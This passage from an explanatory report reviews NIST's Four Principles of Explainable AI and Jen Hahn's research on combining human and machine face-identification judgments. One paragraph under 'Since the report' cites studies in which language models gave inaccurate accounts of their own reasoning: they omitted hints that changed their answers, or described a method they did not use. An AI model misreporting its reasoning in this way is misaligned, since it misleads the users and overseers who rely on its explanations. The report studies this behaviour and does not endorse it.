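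People also misreport which facial features they use to identify someone. The report cites two studies that found this, Rice, Phillips and O'Toole (2013) and Towler, White and Kemp (2017). This matters for court testimony, because an examiner may sincerely name the nose as the reason for an identification that depended on something else. It is also a good reason to record which features specialists look at, as Hahn did in her 2026 study, instead of asking them.

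Phillips and colleagues also cite research in which brain activity related to a decision appeared up to 10 seconds before the person was aware of deciding. This is weaker support, because a decision can begin outside awareness and still rest on the reasons the person later gives.

**Knowledge limits.** People do better here, though they are poor at estimating their ability compared with others. They often know when they have made a mistake, and their confidence in a decision predicts better than chance whether it is right. Zhou and Jenkins (2020) found both patterns with faces. People misjudged how well they would do but lowered their estimates when the task was harder. An eyewitness's confidence is also informative if the police have not influenced it and little time has passed. The link between confidence and accuracy among examiners in the 2018 data fits this evidence.

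### Is the human comparison fair?

This part of the report divided the commenters more than any other. Microsoft (2020) found the comparison informative, and Boggs thought it exposed a double standard, since people expect machines to give explanations that humans often can't. IEEE's AI policy committee wanted NIST to rewrite the section or remove it. The committee thought the draft ignored extensive evidence, from law and from research on expert decisions, that people can explain themselves accurately in some settings. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, objected that the section mixed novices with experts. They suggested a better comparison would be teachers and journalists, whose jobs include explaining complex subjects.

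NIST kept the section and its main conclusion in the final version. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) quotes the draft's "largely unreliable" verdict, and the same words appear in the final version.

The critics are right that the evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks. Choosing a face or a jam requires no training and has little at stake, while a forensic examiner works slowly and may take notes before reaching a conclusion. The research shows that sincere, confident explanations can be false, which is enough to justify testing them, but it does not show how often examiners' explanations are false.

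The section also doesn't provide much of a benchmark, although Phillips and colleagues call it one. For a benchmark, people and machines would have to explain their decisions on the same task, with the same test of accuracy for both. Faces would suit this well because researchers could hide the feature that an examiner or program gave as its main reason and measure how much the judgment changed.

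### What the comments changed

The draft's first principle required reasons for "all outputs." Google objected that this might be impossible for some systems and pointless for others, such as an app that recommends films. It proposed that developers could sometimes explain how a system works in general, with documents such as model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations. The Future of Life Institute (2020), which campaigns on risks from AI, wanted information beyond explanations of outputs, including where training data came from.

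The final version requires reasons for "outputs and/or processes." This wording nominally meets both requests but favors Google's. A lender could satisfy the principle by publishing a general description of its software, without telling a rejected applicant what counted against her. She would have to rely on the law to find that out, or on a regulator who insisted that a general description was not meaningful to her.

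NIST also widened its definition of output to include actions. The draft had described output as the result of a query, which Boggs and Roth (2020), at the University of Maryland, said excluded robots and self-driving cars. NIST left Roth's larger proposal out of the report. It was a fifth principle requiring developers to check before use that a system will behave predictably.

#### Rudin and interpretable models

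Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a more basic objection, that the draft assumed developers would start with a "black box," a model whose workings people can't follow, and then look for ways to explain it (Rudin, 2020). She thinks they should start with a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. An explanation of a black box only approximates the model and may rely on different information.

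Rudin's example was COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a simple linear model, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. She replied that COMPAS does not appear to be linear, so the approximation could depend on race even if COMPAS did not.

The draft had also wrongly attributed to her the claim that deep neural networks are inherently black boxes, when she recommends interpretable neural networks for images. NIST replaced the passage with a shortened version of her suggested text, advising developers to avoid a black box for high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate. NIST also cited newer work on decision trees that she had recommended.

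The report doesn't settle the underlying dispute over whether interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes. Boggs thought that excellent performance and thorough testing could justify trusting a black box. Rudin's case is strongest for data in tables, such as credit records, where small models often do well. For such data, it seems reasonable to make developers show that they need a more complicated model.

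#### Wachter and counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) took nearly the opposite approach. They argued that a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change that would have produced a different result, is enough for people affected by a decision, even if they don't know how the system works. The report gives the example of a missed train that you would have caught if you had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier. Similarly, a rejected borrower might learn that she would have been approved with a slightly higher income. This gives her something to act on and lets the lender keep its software secret.

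A counterfactual is also easy to check by running the system again with the changed input. But there may be many possible changes, and the lender can choose which one to mention. Boggs also pointed out that altering a single pixel can sometimes change an image classifier's answer, so the smallest change may not be a useful explanation for a person.

Phillips and colleagues describe counterfactuals as a common method and mention that they can be tested by measuring how far the changed input is from the original. The final report also omits a "not" and so reverses the position of Wachter and her coauthors, saying they argue that explanations "do need to meet the explanation accuracy property." Hadjimichael had pointed out the missing word in October 2020.

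### A principle without a measure

Hadjimichael also questioned whether knowledge limits should be one of the principles, since it is "not truly a property of an explanation" but a requirement that a system control its own use. The report is inconsistent on this. It presents the principle as a property of explanations, defines it as a rule about when a system may operate, and in the conclusion requires only that the system express its limits.

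Hadjimichael's distinction is sound. The bird classifier follows a rule about its operation when it withholds a species name, and it gives an explanation when it reports that the picture is too blurry. A system could do either without the other. The rule still belongs in a standard for trustworthy AI, because a clear and accurate explanation of a guess may lead people to rely on the guess.

In the report, Phillips and colleagues review ways to measure whether explanations are meaningful and accurate, but they offer none for knowledge limits, a subject on which they say they knew of only limited work. This gap is surprising for a measurement institute, especially as their section on people describes a suitable method, comparing confidence with accuracy. Researchers could do the same for a machine by checking whether it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Hyatt (2020)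 had asked NIST to allow for such calibrated answers, which can be more useful than a refusal. For example, a person assessing risk would want to know if the system estimated a 25% chance of a dangerous outcome.

### Since the report

In 2021 Phillips and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, two-way explanatory dialogue did "not yet exist." Chatbots have since made it common, but a fluent answer about a system's reasons may still be false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models questions with hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how another Claude model added 36 and 59. It combined a rough estimate of the total with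 a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked for its method, it described the standard one of carrying the one. This closely resembles how people explain choices they never made, and it supports the decision to treat explanation accuracy as a separate principle.

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI, in January 2023. The framework refers readers to the Four Principles report but does not adopt the principles as requirements. It distinguishes explainability (how a system works) from interpretability (what an output means in context), much as Broniatowski did in his companion report. On its project page, *AI Research* (2020), NIST also announced a plan for a measurement guide to AI systems that would clarify the field's confusing terminology. NIST no longer updates the page.

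## Combining human and machine judgments, and Hahn's present post

Forensic facial examiners often work in teams, and border officers review the results of face recognition software. The expert tests of 2015 and 2018 showed that averaging separate ratings can greatly improve accuracy. They did not settle whether people gain more by talking to each other, or whether everyone's judgment is worth combining with a machine's. Hahn began working on these questions as a doctoral student.

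### Discussion or averaging

In 2018 Géraldine Jeckeln, Hahn and three colleagues at Dallas compared pairs of students who discussed each decision with pairs whose separate ratings the researchers averaged. They used the 84 upright face pairs from the 2015 test. Each of 96 undergraduates rated half of the face pairs alone and half with a partner, from 1 (sure the faces show the same person) to 5 (sure they show different people).

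Discussion raised the average AUC from about 0.86 to 0.91, and averaging the two partners' solo ratings worked just as well. Averaging the ratings of eight people brought accuracy close to perfect.

Averaging works partly because a rating reflects how confident the rater is. Suppose Ann gives a same-person pair 3 and a different-person pair 2, which is the wrong order, while Ben gives them 1 and 5. Their averages, 2 and 3.5, are in the right order because Ben was sure and Ann was not. If Ben had been sure and wrong, he would have spoiled Ann's answers in the same way. The method therefore needs people who make different mistakes. O'Toole told Fontenot (2018), in *Study looks at collaboration, facial recognition*, that one person may look at the eyes and mouth while another looks at the shape of the face. She added that if everybody used the same information, a group would do no better than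 its best member.

Discussion seems to work differently. The more accurate partner's decisions predicted how well a pair did, and Jeckeln told Fontenot that this partner usually had more influence over the joint answer. O'Toole concluded that investigators in Chicago and Philadelphia could be as accurate working apart as in the same room. That is a fair reading of the accuracy scores, although the participants were students and the study could have missed a small difference. But a court also wants reasons, which averaging doesn't provide, and two examiners who talk can at least agree on what they saw.

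### The proximal accuracy rule

In its profile of Hahn, NIST (2023) listed combining several examiners' decisions among her team's research questions. Averaging sometimes reduces accuracy, since a good judge paired with a poor one may do worse than the good judge alone. Researchers had already found this in other fields. In a study of 140 doctors and more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, combining judgments beat the best doctor in a group only when the doctors were about equally accurate.

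*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that Hahn coauthored, calls this the proximal accuracy rule: two judges' decisions should be combined only when their separate accuracies are similar. The researchers used a three-step method to test whether the rule also holds for a person and a machine.

1. Put the machine's scores on the human scale. A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers and measures the distance between two lists. The researchers set the smallest distance equal to the lowest human rating and the largest distance equal to the highest, and spaced the rest in proportion. In symbols, the new score is (s − s_min) ÷ (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min, where s is a machine distance and h a human rating. If distances ran from 10 to 50 and ratings from 1 to 5, a distance of 40 would become 4.
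2. Average the new score with the person's rating of the same two faces. If the person answered 2, the combined rating is 3.
3. Calculate the AUC of the combined ratings and subtract the AUC of the better partner. If the person scores 0.90, the machine 0.947 and the combination 0.965, the benefit is 0.018.

Subtracting the better partner's score sets a high standard, because a combination that beats the person but not the machine counts as a loss. This is appropriate if the machine could have done the job alone.

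The researchers applied this method to the 73 people in the 2015 study. They used a neural network from 2015 that scored 0.947, compared with 0.687 for the algorithm in the original study. The benefit shrank as the gap in accuracy between partners grew, both for all 2,628 possible pairs of people (r = −0.74) and for each person paired with the machine (r = −0.90).

The machine was more accurate than most of the participants, so the better partner's score was usually the machine's 0.947. For participants less accurate than the machine, the correlation with the machine means only that accurate people helped it more than inaccurate people did, which is not very surprising. It is more useful to know how far below the machine a person can score and still help.

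Phillips and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs for the gap between a person's score and the machine's. If the gap was no larger than the cut-off, they averaged the person's answers with the machine's. Otherwise they used the machine's answers alone. The average AUC across all 73 participants was highest with a cut-off of 0.092. At that cut-off, the rule includes the judgments of a person who scores 0.855, exactly 0.092 below the machine, but not those of a person who scores 0.80, which is 0.147 below.

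The researchers then repeated the analysis on the 184 people in the 2018 study, with the best network from that study, and got a best cut-off of 0.188. They also worked out the best way to divide the participants into human pairs, with each person in only one pair. The average AUCs were:

| Arrangement | 2015 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Selective fusion (combine or replace) | 0.969 | 0.975 |
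| Everyone combined with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Best possible human pairs | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Random human pairs | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |

In the 2015 data, selective fusion was only slightly better on average than combining everyone with the machine, but it made more difference to the worst results. When the researchers combined everyone, 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the machine alone, and the lowest scored 0.874. With selective fusion, none fell below 0.947. In the 2018 data, which included many more people with no training in faces, poor performers lowered the average for combining everyone to below the machine's score.

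Human pairs could match selective fusion in the 2015 data, but only when the researchers chose partners based on how well every possible pair had done. A laboratory could not know this in advance.

### How well the cut-off would work elsewhere

Phillips and colleagues chose each cut-off and measured its benefit on the same data. A very high cut-off combines everyone with the machine, and one below the smallest gap uses the machine alone. Selective fusion with the best cut-off must do at least as well as these two simpler policies, even if the differences among people are mostly luck. Only the size of the advantage is informative, and it is probably overestimated. A stricter test would choose the cut-off with one set of people and faces and apply it to another.

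The large difference between the two cut-offs is a reason to doubt them. The person who scored 0.80 against the machine's 0.947 was 0.147 behind, so the 2015 cut-off would replace that person and the 2018 cut-off would keep them. Both sets of data showed that very weak partners do harm, which is plausible, but neither cut-off is yet reliable enough to be a standard for hiring or staffing.

An employer would also have to know each person's accuracy from an earlier test, whereas the researchers calculated it from the same faces they used to measure the benefit. With only 20 pairs, as in the 2018 study, a few lucky answers could move somebody across the cutoff. The scores are also coarse, since the machine misordered four of the 96 possible comparisons and selective fusion typically misordered three.

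The networks date from 2015 and 2017, and the better the machine, the less people can help. If a machine scored 0.999, a human partner could raise the score by at most 0.001, but a weak partner could still lower it substantially. The acceptable gap would then probably be much smaller, at least for good photographs. People may still be able to help with difficult images, such as those of identical twins.

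The formula also needs a change before anyone uses it with a weak machine. When the gap in accuracy between person and machine is too large, it uses the machine's judgment alone, even if the person is more accurate. This did no harm in the preprint because the machines were too accurate for anyone to outscore them by more than the cut-off. With a machine that scored 0.75, though, the formula would discard the judgment of an examiner who scored 0.97. The researchers' description in words is safer because it uses the more accurate partner when the gap is too large.

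### When a person has the last word

Averaging gives the person's and the machine's judgments equal weight. In the workplace, a person usually sees the machine's answer before deciding, and people often use that answer poorly.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested 160 Americans online. Participants judged 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with advice from a simulated system. The researchers based the advice on a real network but added errors to lower its accuracy to 95%, and told participants this figure. Participants got 82.2% right alone and 91.3% with the advice, less than the 95% they would have scored by always following it.

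Participants seem to have expected this, since only 12 of the 160 predicted that they would be more accurate than the system when they used its advice. Those who said they trusted the system improved more than those who did not, but both groups fell short of 95%. A few people got every pair right with the advice, so a human check can work if the right person does it. An employer could not find that person by asking people to rate themselves, because participants' confidence in their ability had no detectable relationship with their accuracy. The employer would have to test people, which the proximal accuracy rule also requires.

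Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, made the test more like a passport check. Only 16 of the 160 pairs showed different people, and the faces reflected the ethnic mix of London. The researchers used a real system's output, which was right on every pair, and told participants that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The 110 participants rated each pair alone and again after seeing the output. They improved but often overruled the system, and none reached 100% accuracy.

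Some participants saw the system's similarity score, while others saw only "match" or "mismatch." The two groups were about equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but those who saw only the verdict leaned more toward answering "match." They also gained as much confidence from the system's borderline decisions as from its clear ones. At a border, these tendencies could let someone through on another person's passport, so Mueller and colleagues recommend showing officers the score.

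Averaging would limit the damage from a mistaken override, since the system's rating would still count for half. But it could not have improved on the system in this experiment, because the system's score was already perfect. Participants in both studies were members of the public, and trained examiners may be better at deciding when to disagree with the system.

People can also follow a machine too readily. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a photograph of a criminal with three possible matches, each with a randomly assigned similarity score. They thought faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal.

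In this task, 74% of participants identified one of the three candidates as the criminal, although all three were presumably innocent. Some would probably have done so without any scores, so the 74% does not measure the effect of the machine alone. People rely on the software more under time pressure, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). Asking for a person's rating before showing the machine's answer would at least record an independent judgment.

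### Whole faces and single features

Averaging works best when the partners make different mistakes, so it matters what specialists look at. Hahn's 2026 study, in which 27 specialists uncovered a hidden face one feature at a time, also examined how they adapt to different faces. Hahn and colleagues first had 34 non-specialists from NIST and the FBI rate how similar each feature looked in pairs of different people. On average, ears looked the most different and necks the most similar, but the ratings varied widely from pair to pair.

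Over 24 trials, specialists who could choose which features to uncover were less likely to pick one that looked alike in the two visible faces. This makes sense because similar noses, for example, don't help identify which of the two people is in the hidden photograph. The specialists still uncovered noses and mouths fairly often, although these features led to less accurate answers than ears did.

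The findings are relevant to guidelines from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which call for examiners to describe and compare features across the entire face. The FBI trains police in line with this guidance. Hahn and colleagues suggest telling specialists which features tend to be most useful, so that reviewers under time pressure can look at those first and examiners can check that they have not neglected them. They do not propose replacing the full comparison.

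That caution is justified, because the scoring rewarded participants for stopping early. A wrong answer scored 300 points less than a right one, and each extra feature took away 30 points. Another look therefore raised the expected score only if it increased the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points, which is impossible for someone already 93% sure. In casework, another look takes only time and may prevent a mistake that sends an innocent person to prison.

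Participants also knew that one of the two visible people had to be the right answer. An examiner with a suspect's photograph has no such guarantee, because the security footage may show someone else. An ear that distinguishes two candidates may not be enough to rule out everyone else. The study supports adding advice about ears to the guidelines, and perhaps about foreheads after more testing, but it does not support shortening a full examination.

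Hahn and colleagues also suggest that specialists could help train face recognition software by marking useful features. They cite research in which neural networks became more accurate when given information from the areas super-recognizers looked at. But software trained to use the same features as specialists could start to make the same mistakes, and averaging its answers with theirs would then help less.

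### Hahn's post at NIST

Hahn works in the Human-Centered Technologies Group of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. According to NIST's *Human-Centered Technologies Group Staff* (updated April 2026), she studies human-AI collaboration as well as faces, focusing on how to measure and design effective teamwork. Phillips, Yates and Greene, her coauthors on the Four Principles report, belong to the same group.

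She also serves on the Human Factors Task Group and Standards Review Panel of the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science, which works on standards for forensic laboratories. Earlier, on assignment as a statistical research analyst, she studied NIST's workforce data and helped carry out strategic plans. NIST lists this work under the Director's Office, while Hahn lists it on her web page under the Diversity, Equity, and Inclusivity Office.

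Her division was called Information Access in 2021 and Technology Testing and Evaluation in the 2025 preprint. NIST almost certainly renamed it rather than moving her. The old entry in NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory Divisions* and the new page, *Technology Test and Evaluation Division*, describe its mission in the same words. Mark Przybocki, another coauthor of the Four Principles report, was chief under the old name in an April 2024 chart, NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory* (2024). NIST's *Technology Test and Evaluation Division Staff* lists him as chief under the new name. The change therefore came between April 2024 and October 2025.

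Hahn does not appear to have published a talk or essay of her own about AI. On her web page, she mentions her part in the explainable AI project but gives no opinion on where the field should go. Her published positions on AI are those she shares with her coauthors.
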